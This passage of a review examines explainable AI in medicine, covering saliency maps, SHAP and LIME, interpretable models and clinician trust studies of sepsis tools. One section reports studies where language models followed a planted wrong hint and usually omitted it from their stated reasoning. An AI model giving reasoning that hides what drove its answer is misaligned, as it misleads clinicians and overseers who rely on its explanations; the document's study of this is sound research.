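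A heat map can reveal that a model uses the wrong part of an image. Padmanabhan and colleagues mention a pneumonia model that relied on marks specific to particular hospitals instead of on the disease. A bright patch over such a mark would be a clear warning, but a patch over the lung is less informative. Rudin shows two almost identical heat maps for one photograph of a dog, one explaining the label "Siberian husky" and the other "transverse flute". Similarly, a patch over the left lung could appear whether the model had detected pneumonia, fluid or an old scar.

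### Similar cases and counterfactuals

Software can also search the training records for the patients that the model treats as most similar to the current one and show them to the doctor. Imrie and colleagues describe two ways to use these records. If the doctor thinks the patients are not alike, the model's logic may be flawed. If the model's predictions for the earlier patients were wrong, its prediction for the current one is doubtful. However, the doctor can't see why the model treats the patients as similar. Two women with pneumonia might match because of their infections or because they came from the same nursing home.

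Some models predict by measuring how closely a patient resembles a set of typical cases, called prototypes, so the cases shown as the explanation are the ones the model used. *Applications of artificial intelligence in non–small cell lung cancer*, a review, recommends such designs where feasible. It also recommends models that first detect features radiologists have names for, such as a tumour's spiky outline, and then predict from those.

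A counterfactual explanation describes a slightly different patient for whom the model would make a different prediction. Suppose the alarm in the sepsis example sounds when the predicted risk reaches 30%. With normal lactate the risk would have been 16%, and with normal blood pressure 22%, so either change would have prevented the alarm. If the screen shows only one of these changes, the reader may conclude that the other doesn't matter. Imrie and colleagues warn about this kind of misreading.

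Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by entering the changed values, but counterfactuals sound like medical advice. *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026) tested several kinds of explanation with ten clinicians. One sample read "Reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would decrease risk by 15%", and a clinician commented, "I can tell the patient what to change". The sample describes only the model's output, and a change that lowers the predicted risk may not help the patient, as with the blood pressure drugs in the PREDICT model.

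### Text from a language model

Language models can give reasons in ordinary sentences. A model may write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers a medical question. Or one model may calculate a risk score and a separate language model may write a paragraph to explain it.

When a separate model writes the explanation, it has no information about the calculation unless developers supply it. If they supply the Shapley values, it can put them into words, but the explanation will have the same limits as the values. If they supply only the patient's record and a score of 71, it can produce a well-informed guess. It might write that high lactate and falling blood pressure point to sepsis, which is medically sound even if the sepsis model gave neither finding any weight. The doctor could not tell from the text whether the sepsis model had used those findings.

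### What makes an explanation faithful

Faithfulness to what produced the prediction differs from plausibility, which is how sensible the explanation looks to someone who knows the subject.

When two models give similar outputs, that is poor evidence that they calculate those outputs in the same way, as a dispute outside medicine illustrates. American courts use a commercial program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the program's scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that COMPAS was biased by race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may use only factors such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. ProPublica's model could therefore reproduce the scores fairly well and still be wrong about how COMPAS calculates them. This doesn't show that COMPAS is fair.

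Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, break faithfulness into four conditions. Applied to a written explanation of a sepsis score, they are:

- Causal relevance: each stated reason makes a difference to the score.
- Causal dependence: the score results from the stated reasons, not from something else that the text covers up.
- Completeness: the text leaves out no important influence.
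- Soundness: the steps follow proper standards of reasoning.

The fourth is a questionable test of faithfulness, because a model can reason badly and an accurate account of its reasoning would then include the bad reasoning. Barez and colleagues partly concede this. They also require the text to cover the internal computations that matter, but not every one.

That concession bears on Rudin's argument that post-hoc explanations must be wrong in some cases, since one that matched the black box in every case would be the model itself and could replace the black box. But a doctor needs only a true statement about one prediction, and a statement such as "With normal blood pressure the score would have been 22%" can be exactly true of a black box. Rudin's practical worry is harder to dismiss. If an explanation method is right about the model 90% of the time, it misdescribes one prediction in ten,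 and the doctor doesn't know which.

Researchers test whether an explanation is true of a model by changing something, such as the model's weights or the wording of a question, and checking whether the explanation and the output respond as they should. They use this indirect method because nobody can look up the true reasons inside a black box and compare them with the explanation. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) argues that indirect testing is unavoidable, because a checklist can verify what a model has stated but not why it stated it.

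### Testing heat maps

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known test of this kind. The researchers replaced the learned weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output, and redrew the heat maps at each stage. A fully randomised network has lost everything it learned, so a map that depends on the learning should change. Maps from two methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, stayed the same throughout. They closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in a picture without using a trained model. Plain Grad-CAM passed the test, as did the simplest method, which measures how strongly the output responds to each pixel.

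Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which left no real relationship between image and label to learn. Guided backpropagation still highlighted parts of the image that would look reasonable to a viewer. They concluded that judging heat maps by eye can mislead. In their medical example, a map that stayed the same after someone assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random could not have explained anything about how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

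*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes depends on the task. Guided backpropagation also passed when the images contained more than one object and only one of them determined the label. A method that fails the original test may therefore still be useful for other tasks. Passing shows only that the map depends on the model in some way.

Other researchers compare heat maps with radiologists' markings. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), by Adriel Saporta and colleagues, tested seven methods. Harvard Medical School reported the result under the title *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*. The study found that Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on findings that were small or had complex shapes.

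In November 2026, saliency maps were still less accurate than radiologists at locating findings. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them on 25,554 X-rays from that hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. For 520 findings at Stanford, radiologists had marked the most representative point, which fell inside the reference outline 88.8% of the time. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside it 57.5% of the time for one network and 38.1% for the other. The better network's maps located an enlarged heart in 96% of cases at the first hospital, but thickening of the lung's lining in only 5% of cases in Hanoi.

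Results on other scans vary widely. Grad-CAM highlighted the right place 91% of the time in *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist examined 150 heat maps of a conventional network. Of these, 37 highlighted the correct slice of the scan, and none highlighted the core of the lesion.

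A heat map can disagree with radiologists and still be faithful to the model. If a model diagnoses a collapsed lung by detecting the tube that doctors have already inserted to treat it, a faithful map would highlight the tube, which radiologists would not count as a sign of the disease. A map that highlighted the lung would match their judgment but misrepresent the model. Comparisons with experts therefore measure plausibility, and faithfulness must be tested separately. *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* reports the two separately. Both networks that Chapagai and colleagues trained passed the randomisation test, which showed that their maps depended on what the networks had learned, but the maps often highlighted areas away from the disease.

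If so, a doctor might at least be able to spot a wrong diagnosis from an odd-looking map. That would be valuable, because 47% to 66% of the networks' positive findings were false, depending on the network and the site. Chapagai and colleagues measured how concentrated each map was on the chest and tested whether this separated correct findings from false ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, map concentration scored 0.484 for the better network at the first hospital. A simple measure of confidence, the distance between the network's score and its decision threshold, scored 0.646. In Hanoi, map concentration did better, at 0.618, but still worse than confidence, at 0.685.

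Keeping only the more confident half of the Hanoi findings lowered the share of false ones from 56.6% to 42.1%. Keeping the half with the most concentrated maps lowered it only to 50.3%, and at the first hospital, selecting findings this way slightly raised the share of false ones. Adding the map to the confidence measures brought a negligible gain at best. But the measure of concentration is coarse. Nearly all of the better network's maps, including those for false findings, were concentrated on the chest, and a radiologist might notice a bright patch on the wrong lung that the measure would not detect.

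### When two methods disagree

Different methods can explain the same prediction differently. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of data scientists said they had encountered such disagreements in their daily work. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found that, on a set of heart disease records, several versions of SHAP agreed on the ten most important factors, while LIME ranked the factors differently. Chapagai and colleagues similarly found that, on X-rays, Grad-CAM and SHAP agreed fairly well for one of the networks, and LIME often agreed with neither.

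It is tempting to conclude that at least one of the methods must be wrong. The sepsis example shows why this doesn't follow.

| Rule for assigning points | Lactate | Low blood pressure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the finding to the baseline | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Remove the finding from the full case | 24 | 18 | 42 |
| Average over both orders (Shapley) | 18 | 12 | 30 |

Every number in the table is true of the model. The first row shows how much each finding alone would change the risk, and the second shows how much the risk would fall if that finding became normal. A doctor who wants to know whether the alarm depends on a doubtful blood pressure reading needs the 18 in the second row. A doctor who used the 12 from the SHAP chart would underestimate how much the reading matters.

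Some disagreement between explanations is noise. LIME fits its simple model to random variations of the patient's data, so two runs on the same patient can differ. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) examined the effect of sorting measurements into bands instead of using exact values. With three bands, about 5% of the total SHAP contributions shifted, even when the prediction hardly changed. That is enough to reorder the factors in the middle of the list, though those at the top stayed in place. With five or more bands, LIME's explanations changed no more than they did between two runs on identical data.

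### How critical-care clinicians react to disagreement

Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from intensive care units across Australia between February and July 2024, and showed them two conflicting explanations of the same alert. Half had more than 20 years' experience. Eleven had used decision-support software, none of it based on AI.

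The clinicians looked at a prototype built on a real model from a Queensland hospital. The model predicts, up to eight hours ahead, whether a patient's early warning score will call for a response. For each of two patients, the clinicians saw the vital signs of the last 24 hours, the diagnoses and the alert. They also saw two lists of the three main factors behind the alert, one from each explanation method. Both alerts were correct, but the lists differed. For one patient, the vital sign that later triggered the alarm was at the top of the first list but missing from the second. For the other patient, both lists contained the triggering sign but ranked it differently.

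Most of the clinicians did not mind the disagreement much, as long as the alert was accurate. A senior doctor said that different evidence often leads to the same conclusion. A senior nurse said she would take an alert seriously even if "the explanation's not that great", because it was the staff's job to find out what was wrong. Six of the 14 said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. Twelve saw the explanation as a prompt to examine the patient and weigh everything else they knew.

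They did care about the content, however. Twelve said that agreement with their own thinking fostered trust. One doctor preferred the second method because "it fits with my ground truth", and another said that a plausible explanation would make him reconsider his own view. Three worried about ambiguous factors, including the senior doctor who had no objection to conflicting lists. He said that information out of context was enough to make him less certain.

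The clinicians judged the lists by how well they matched the patient and their own reasoning, and could not check them against the model, so their reactions have little to do with faithfulness. The researchers counted an explanation as correct if it matched the vital sign that triggered the alarm, which is also closer to a test of plausibility. The model makes its prediction hours before the alarm and could have relied on other signs that were changing first. If it did, the list that looked wrong might have been the faithful one.

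The study's design also limits what we can conclude from the clinicians' tolerance. Rahman and colleagues chose correct alerts to see whether poor explanations would lead people to dismiss good predictions, and these clinicians mostly did not dismiss them. With a false alarm, two conflicting lists might have given clinicians a useful reason for doubt or might have gone unnoticed, and these interviews can't show which. The researchers also conclude that explanations matter less as staff gain experience with a tool. This is a reasonable inference from what the clinicians said, but none of them had used the tool in practice, and the study did not follow them over time.

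### Whether stated reasoning drives a language model's answer

Medical tests of whether language models' explanations are true of the model have so far mostly used exam questions. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues gave 100 such questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5, all since replaced by newer models. The models answered in up to five steps and quoted part of the question as the basis for each step. The researchers then blacked out one quoted passage at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer.

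This is less serious than it looks, because exam questions tend to contain several clues to the same diagnosis. A doctor who cites fever, a stiff neck and a rash as reasons to suspect meningitis would still suspect it if the question left out the rash, even though all three reasons were genuine. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing one step at a time gives only a lower bound on how much the steps matter.

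Their other main test is more damaging. They added a line to each question stating that a particular wrong option was correct. ChatGPT chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%, and accuracy dropped by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases. The other two almost never did, so a reader would usually have seen the wrong answer explained with no mention of the hint. But the position of the correct option, which had swayed earlier models, made little difference to these three.

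Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested six mostly smaller models on 150 exam questions. Each model named the clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers then removed those concepts from the question one at a time. The score is the share of cited concepts whose removal changes the answer. One question described a newborn with a cleft palate, a small jaw and a heart defect, and GPT-4o-mini cited five concepts. Removing the heart defect changed its answer, but removing the facial features did not. Three of the five removals changed the answer, for a score of 0.60. The average over all models and questions was 0.233.

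Correct answers scored lower than incorrect ones, 0.212 against 0.398. Bolla and colleagues suspect that the models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. A less worrying interpretation is that the score partly measures how firm an answer is. Several clues support a firm answer, so removing one does not change it, whereas almost any change can alter a less firm answer. The data also fit this interpretation, because the concepts the models cited mattered least on the questions where they gave the same answer every time.

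Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) avoided part of this difficulty in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* by examining the reasoning as well as the answer. They made small clinical edits to questions from four medical benchmarks, such as reversing the severity of a condition, negating a finding or changing the patient's age. When they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness" in one question, Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about the acute form and recommended the same drug.

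In the 11 models with readable reasoning, 72.9% of such edits changed neither the reasoning nor the answer. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so keeping it was usually not a mistake. Some edits, such as a different age, may also have been irrelevant. But corrupting the written reasoning left accuracy unchanged, and the models did no better with a chain of thought than without one. The written reasoning therefore seems to have contributed little to the answers on these questions. Most of the 11 models were small, and their rates ranged from 26% to 96%, so the average is a poor guide to any particular model.

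A model's explanations sometimes include the factors that most affected its answers. For one medical question in *Walk the Talk?* (2025), GPT-4o's explanations usually mentioned the two factors with the greatest effect, the vital signs and the physical examination. But for another question, Claude's explanations often left out the patient's symptoms, which had affected its answers most.

Outside medicine, Barez and colleagues report tests in which researchers included an answer in the question as a hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Barez and colleagues also note other researchers' warning that such tests can overstate the problem. An explanation that omits the hint is incomplete, but the reasons it gives may still have influenced the answer. The tests nonetheless show that a fluent explanation can omit a decisive influence,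 and that a reader can't detect the omission from the text alone.

Many developers rely on a model's stated reasoning anyway. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought. Of the 35 on medical AI, 14 made central claims about systems for clinical use that would fail if the stated reasoning did not reflect the model's actual reasoning. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* points out that medicine still lacks faithfulness tests that use free text and follow a patient over time.

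### Interpretable models and their cost in accuracy

All this testing is necessary because the explanation is separate from the model. Rudin would remove the separation by using interpretable models, which provide their own explanations. Such an explanation is faithful because it is the model's actual calculation. A hospital that explains a black box has two models to troubleshoot, and either can be wrong. Rudin regards the approximations that many methods produce as summaries of a model's predictions and would prefer that people stopped calling them explanations.

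Rudin argues that, with tables of meaningful measurements, simple models tend to predict about as well as complex ones once developers have prepared the data properly. She calls it a myth that black boxes must predict better, which is the usual objection to simple models. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the methods' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped the team more than the choice of method did, because it exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from.

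Recent results on medical records mostly support her. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), an explainable boosting machine had an area under the curve of 0.8430, compared with 0.8440 for the most accurate black box. The explainable model scored all 88,413 people in the test set in a tenth of a second, while that black box took about 19 minutes. The additive pneumonia model had likewise matched a random forest. But in *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (2026), a score that staff can read reached 0.91, compared with 0.94 for a black box. A hospital might accept the lower accuracy for a score that its nurses can check, especially if the extra accuracy would rarely change what they do.

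*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) concludes, by contrast, that an accurate black box with post-hoc explanations gives up little of what an interpretable model would have shown. Its black box scored 0.917 and an additive model 0.900. New predictors built from the black box's explanations alone performed nearly as well as the black box itself, so the explanations evidently carried most of the predictive information. They may not have identified the factors that the black box used, however, because a model can reproduce another's outputs using different factors, as the COMPAS dispute showed.

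These comparisons all use tabular data. For images and free text, Imrie and colleagues note that black boxes are now standard. Rudin argues that developers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, for example by having them compare cases, but accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for images. A hospital choosing a sepsis score can reasonably ask for a readable model first and make the vendor show what the hospital would lose by using it. For software that reads chest X-rays, the hospital will usually have to accept a black box, and the heat maps that come with it are a weaker guide to its mistakes than its confidence scores.

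## What clinicians say they need, and what they adopt

In surveys, most clinicians say that understanding a model would help them trust it. Yet staff at several American hospitals have regularly used sepsis models they did not understand. Surveys therefore seem to support Premise 3, that people do not trust predictions whose reasons they cannot see, more strongly than observations of tools in use do.

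### Ten clinicians in Toronto

Tonekaboni and colleagues interviewed ten clinicians at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. Half were still in training, and all already knew something about machine learning. Each spent 45 to 60 minutes discussing an imaginary tool of a kind the hospital had not yet introduced. In the intensive care version, an alarm warned of an imminent cardiac arrest that the patient's doctor had not suspected. In the emergency version, the tool gave a high-risk score to a patient who looked well.

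The clinicians saw explanations mainly as a way to justify their own decisions to patients and colleagues. They wanted to know which variables produced a prediction so they could compare it with their own judgement. They would accept a less accurate model if they could see why it fell short, for instance because it lacked part of the patient's history. Explanations based on similar past cases appealed to them less, at least when time is short. They also considered a certainty score a kind of explanation.

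The clinicians expected their trust to change with use. When they first adopted a model, they would look at familiar measures, such as the share of true cases it catches. Their continued use would depend on whether it kept being right about their own patients. A model could pass that test without giving any reasons, so these clinicians' idea of trust was broader than the one in premise 3. The scenarios also made explanations look especially useful, because in both, the model's prediction contradicted the doctor's judgment. The clinicians might have asked for reasons less often if an alarm had been about a patient who was visibly getting worse.

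### Agreeing that understanding builds trust

*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in early 2025, most of them from intensive care and emergency departments. Forty-five (79%) agreed that understanding an AI system's outputs increases trust, and all 57 rated transparency as important or very important. Only 27 (47%) agreed that AI provides reliable insights.

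The survey did not ask respondents to give up anything else in exchange for understanding, so it was easy to agree that understanding is good. Respondents wanted nearly everything on the list, with 91% giving high importance to a tool that does not disrupt their work, 88% to better patient outcomes and 84% to agreement with clinical judgement. Only 22 of the 57 had used AI in their clinical work. Of these, 12 named lack of trust as a barrier, 12 insufficient training and seven disruption to workflow. Darla and colleagues recruited through mailing lists, flyers and word of mouth, so they could not work out how many people had ignored the invitation.

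Trust also depended on how ill the patient was. For a stable patient on a ward, 75% said they would trust an AI recommendation, but only 47% would for a deteriorating patient and 44% for a critically ill one, the patients for whom a warning might matter most. The questions varied the patient's condition but not the quality of the explanation, so something other than the explanation lowered trust.

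Eleven clinicians also gave interviews and compared mock alerts. The alerts came from a trial of software that identifies infected patients who may be more likely to survive with a balanced salt solution than with ordinary saline. Seven preferred a fuller explanation with a link to the study behind the recommendation, and two preferred a short message with a link. Ten preferred an alert they could choose to act on over one they had to opt out of. Eight preferred the version that did not mention AI. Each pair of alerts differed in several ways, so these choices can't be attributed to a single feature.

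All 11 said that explainability mattered, and several praised the link to the study. A study can give a doctor good reason to believe that the treatment works, but it doesn't show how the software picked out this patient. Clinicians who ask for transparency may therefore want evidence, and survey answers about "transparency" alone won't show whether they want that or an explanation of the software.

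Reviews of such studies have the same difficulty. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Workers* (Tun, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) grouped the findings of 27 studies under eight themes, including transparency, training, ease of use, reliability, validation, legal and ethical questions, and control over the tool. The studies varied too much in design for a more detailed analysis, so the list shows what health workers bring up but not how much each item affects what they do.

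### Explanations when the model disagrees

The clinicians in a study of HIV care were more specific about when they would look at an explanation. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) showed a prototype to 16 staff who provide HIV care in South Carolina, including doctors, pharmacists, nurses and social workers. The prototype displayed a patient's risk of viral failure, meaning that treatment no longer keeps the virus suppressed. Its model uses a year of records to predict the next four months, and LIME generated the explanations. The participants saw three example patients, with risk levels that the researchers had filled in for illustration.

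Wu and colleagues report that participants wanted more transparency when a prediction differed from their own view. One clinician said they might click to see the reasons if the system gave a high risk and they had judged it moderate or low, but probably not if the two agreed. The researchers quote only this clinician on the point and did not count how often anyone opened an explanation. Still, the pattern matches the Toronto scenarios, and it is plausible because a doctor who disagrees with a prediction has to work out whether the model is wrong or they have missed something, while one who agrees has little to gain from reading the reasons. If clinicians behave this way, they will rarely read the explanation when they and the model have made the same mistake.

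Participants differed on how much detail they wanted. One had no interest in the weight of each factor. Another wanted percentages, because if homelessness accounted for 15 points of a patient's risk, a social worker could try to find housing. A third said that if half the risk came from a patient's inability to travel, that would be the first thing to fix. The last two assumed that removing a factor would lower the patient's risk by that factor's share of the prediction, a mistake illustrated by the blood pressure drugs in the PREDICT model. They may well be right that housing matters, but they know this from working with patients who have nowhere to receive their medicines, not from the model's weights.

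Seeing the model's inputs did help the clinicians find fault with it. They looked first for the viral load and the count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV attacks. Several then said a useful model would also have to consider housing, money, insurance or family support. A risk score alone would have hidden that these factors were missing. One clinician had a more basic objection, saying, "I need something to intervene on." This clinician could already judge the risk from the viral load, so explaining the prediction would not have made it more useful.

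In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) had five of the nine psychologists who screen applicants for a Danish online therapy service try a working model on invented patients. The model uses questionnaire answers to recommend treatment for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia. For each option, the screen showed a shape that was narrow when the prediction was certain and wide when it was uncertain. The answers that counted for and against the recommendation appeared below the shape.

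One invented patient was afraid of bridges and heights. His total questionnaire scores, which the psychologists usually relied on, were low. The model recommended treatment for a specific phobia, mainly because he had answered that he had one. Several psychologists were surprised because they had overlooked that answer. The explanation led them to something they could check in the record, which is probably the most useful thing a list of factors can do. One psychologist, however, noticed the phobia from the prediction alone.

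The psychologists' trust grew as they worked through the cases, partly because the model's predictions kept matching their own judgments. One said so and added, "who knows if I'm wrong and this is wrong as well." They were willing to let the model send clear cases on to an interview, but not to let it reject applicants or make diagnoses. They also wished they had the applicants' own written descriptions, which the model did not use. The explanations had persuaded them that the model's reasoning resembled a screener's, but they still wanted evidence that it was valid before using it in practice. Kelly and colleagues had not given them any test results. The model's balanced accuracy was 0.79, meaning that it matched the clinic's own choice for 79% of patients on average across the four treatments.

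### Requests for test results and limits of use

When researchers ask clinicians more open questions about what they want to know, many of the answers concern how developers built and tested the model. *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, 2026) reports interviews with eight hospital clinicians in the Netherlands and eight people who develop or introduce medical AI. The clinicians wanted to know which patients the training data came from, how many there were and whom the developers had left out, so that they could judge whether their own patient resembled those in the data.

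They also wanted results they could use to make decisions. One clinician pointed out that a model with an area under the curve of 0.88 could still be a bad choice if it had the wrong balance between missed cases and false alarms for the question at hand. Another clinician could work out what the measures meant but could not say whether a given value was good.

Warnings about limits caused more disagreement. Some of the AI experts wanted the software to block predictions for patients outside the model's intended range. Some clinicians preferred to decide for themselves, and one remarked that a patient of 72 may be fitter than another in their sixties. But clinicians can also use a model for decisions it wasn't designed to support. Mingels gives the example of INFLUENCE, which estimates the risk of breast cancer returning in patients who have completed curative treatment. Others used it to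 guide the choice of first treatment, which led to inadequate recommendations. A list of the factors behind each prediction might still have looked sensible, because the problem was that people were using the tool for the wrong decision.

The interviewers showed every participant three standard formats for describing a model. Participants preferred the first page of Model Facts, a short sheet based on drug labels, although it lacked details they considered essential about the patients in the training data. All three formats describe a model as a whole, which may have led participants to talk less about individual predictions. The sample was also small, and probably keener than average, because 18 of the 26 clinicians invited did not take part.

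A study of software that interprets electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, challenges premise 3 more directly. In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* (Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues, 2025), 23 British clinicians discussed this software. Current machines print an automatic reading, but most of the clinicians distrusted it, and several had learned in training to ignore it. One recalled being terrified by a printout that listed a serious heart attack they could not find in the trace. Asked about future AI, most had no particular preference for understanding how it reached a decision, as long as it was highly accurate. One doctor said that in practice "I actually want to know less," because there was already too much to deal with.

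This finding has some credibility because the researchers were developing an explainable algorithm themselves and had no obvious reason to play down its appeal. But the clinicians were imagining a system with guaranteed accuracy, which no hospital can buy. Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues also defined explainability as the ability to understand every step, which is far more than a list of factors provides. The same clinicians liked a coloured trace that showed which part of the recording the algorithm had used. One said that the colouring automatically added weight to the conclusion, though it might also add weight to a wrong one.

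Clinicians therefore disagree about premise 3. Emory's clinicians overwhelmingly said that understanding increases trust, while most of the British clinicians would do without understanding if the accuracy were good enough. The Australian critical-care clinicians who tolerated conflicting explanations of correct alerts were closer to the British group. Evidence that the model works for patients like theirs seems to matter to all of these groups, whether or not they also want explanations. However, they were all commenting on prototypes or future tools, except when the British clinicians discussed older machines whose readings they ignored.

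### Sepsis Watch, a model without reasons

The team that built Duke's Sepsis Watch decided not to explain its scores. Sendak and colleagues give two reasons. First, regulations promote the same treatment for sepsis whatever its cause, so knowing what raised a score would seldom change what the physician did. Second, experts often disagree about whether a patient has sepsis, so there is no agreed reasoning for a model to match.

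The nurses who watched the tablet saw each patient's risk category and clinical information about the patient that Duke's clinicians had chosen. This information did not explain how the model worked. Emergency physicians did not see the screen and heard about warnings from a nurse by phone, so trusting a warning meant trusting the nurse as well as the model.

The team worked on trust in other ways. Front-line physicians proposed the project in 2016, and the developers trained the model on data from Duke's own patients. Clinicians reviewed patient records to choose the threshold for a high-risk warning. The system then ran silently for three months, and four clinical experts who had helped design it had access during that time. At staff meetings, the team presented cases the model had got wrong as well as ones it had caught early. A one-page Model Facts sheet gave the model's accuracy and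 a warning against using it in intensive care without further evaluation. The team also registered a clinical trial, set targets for improvement and discussed turning the system off if it missed them.

Nobody had planned it, but once the system was running, the nurses began opening the patient's record before phoning the physician, so that they could describe the whole case and answer questions. The physicians therefore heard a nurse's reasons for suspecting sepsis rather than an explanation of the model's score. Sendak and colleagues conclude that a clinical decision must be explainable but a model's output need not be, and that getting from the output to a decision takes considerable work.

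Their conclusion suggests a better version of premise 3, which is that people may need reasons before they act, but those reasons can come from the patient's record. The physician can check such reasons at the bedside, unlike an explanation of the score. But a nurse who looks for signs of sepsis in a sick patient's record will often find some, even if the model's warning is wrong.

Duke's experience shows that staff can work with an unexplained model, but it doesn't show how much they relied on it. Sendak and colleagues do not report how often physicians agreed with the nurses, and the nurses were required to make their calls. The paper is also largely the developers' account of their own system, though one contributor was a separately funded anthropologist who did 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation across the project.

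### TREWS and its starred measurements

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis model from Johns Hopkins University, gave its users a simple explanation, described in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022). When an alert appeared, a page in the patient's record listed the measurements the model had used and put a star beside the most important ones. To choose these, the software replaced each value in turn with the population average, recalculated the risk, and starred the values that made the greatest difference. This is close to the rule of removing one finding from the full case. The page did not show the size of each change, so a doctor could see that lactate mattered but not how much.

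Over two years at five hospitals, TREWS produced 31,591 alerts, and clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of them. They evaluated 53% of all alerts within an hour and 73% within three hours. According to Henry and colleagues, most comparable systems either get responses to 6% to 45% of alerts or need dedicated staff.

But clinicians can respond to an alert without relying on it. The page asked them to confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it, and any of these apparently counted as an evaluation. Clinicians kept responding even though they confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated, or about 10,700 alerts. That looks more like appropriate reliance than blind trust, but the figures don't show whether they confirmed the right alerts.

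Between October 2018 and April 2019, Henry and colleagues interviewed 13 doctors and seven nurses at one of the hospitals, all of whom had used TREWS for at least six months. None fully understood the machine learning behind it, and some wrongly believed it only checked whether measurements had crossed fixed limits, as the hospital's previous alert had done. They did not think understanding its logic in a particular case would change their decisions.

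The clinicians instead credited their trust to watching how the system behaved with different patients, to recommendations from colleagues or heads of department and, for some, to reading about how the developers tested it. One emergency physician wanted to know whether the patients in those tests were similar to the physician's own. Staff could also ask the development team questions, request changes and adjust how sensitive the alerts were.

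The TREWS study can't establish whether the stars made a difference, because everyone in it had them on the page. Henry and colleagues report that lack of time kept clinicians from exploring features such as these, but seeing a star takes only a glance, and a doctor who saw one beside a high lactate may have found the alert more believable without remembering why. The sample was also less likely to include people who had given up on the system, since it consisted of clinicians who used it daily and agreed to an interview.

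The timing of the alerts may also have contributed to the clinicians' trust. After feedback from staff, the developers made the system wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before it raised an alert. This lost some of the advantage of early prediction, but doctors could now check at the bedside whether an alert made sense. When the researchers asked what would persuade clinicians to act before any symptoms appeared, the clinicians' suggestions included evidence from a clinical trial and the experience of dismissing an alert for a patient who turned out to have sepsis.

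In a study by Roy Adams and colleagues, mortality among patients with sepsis was 18.7% lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody evaluated it in that time (Freethink, *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*). This gives some support to premise 1, that predictions help only if someone acts on them. But overloaded teams may be late both to answer alerts and to treat patients. Although the researchers adjusted for many such differences, they describe the result as an association. Several of them disclosed financial ties to Bayesian Health (Medical Xpress, 2022), a company also listed among the affiliations in Henry and colleagues' paper.

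### Other reasons to use a tool or ignore it

Staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from Epic's sepsis model in 2023. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, attributes this to alert fatigue and workload as much as to the model's failings. The model also tended to flag patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis, and a clear explanation would not make such late alerts more useful. It reportedly identified high-risk patients correctly 87% of the time, but only 63% of the time when it used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis.

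The commentary suggests that involving clinicians in the design of TREWS was a major cause of its better results. That is reasonable, but the gap between 13% and 89% can't establish it, because Epic's model and TREWS also differed in their training data, their definition of sepsis, the hospitals that used them and the support that staff received.

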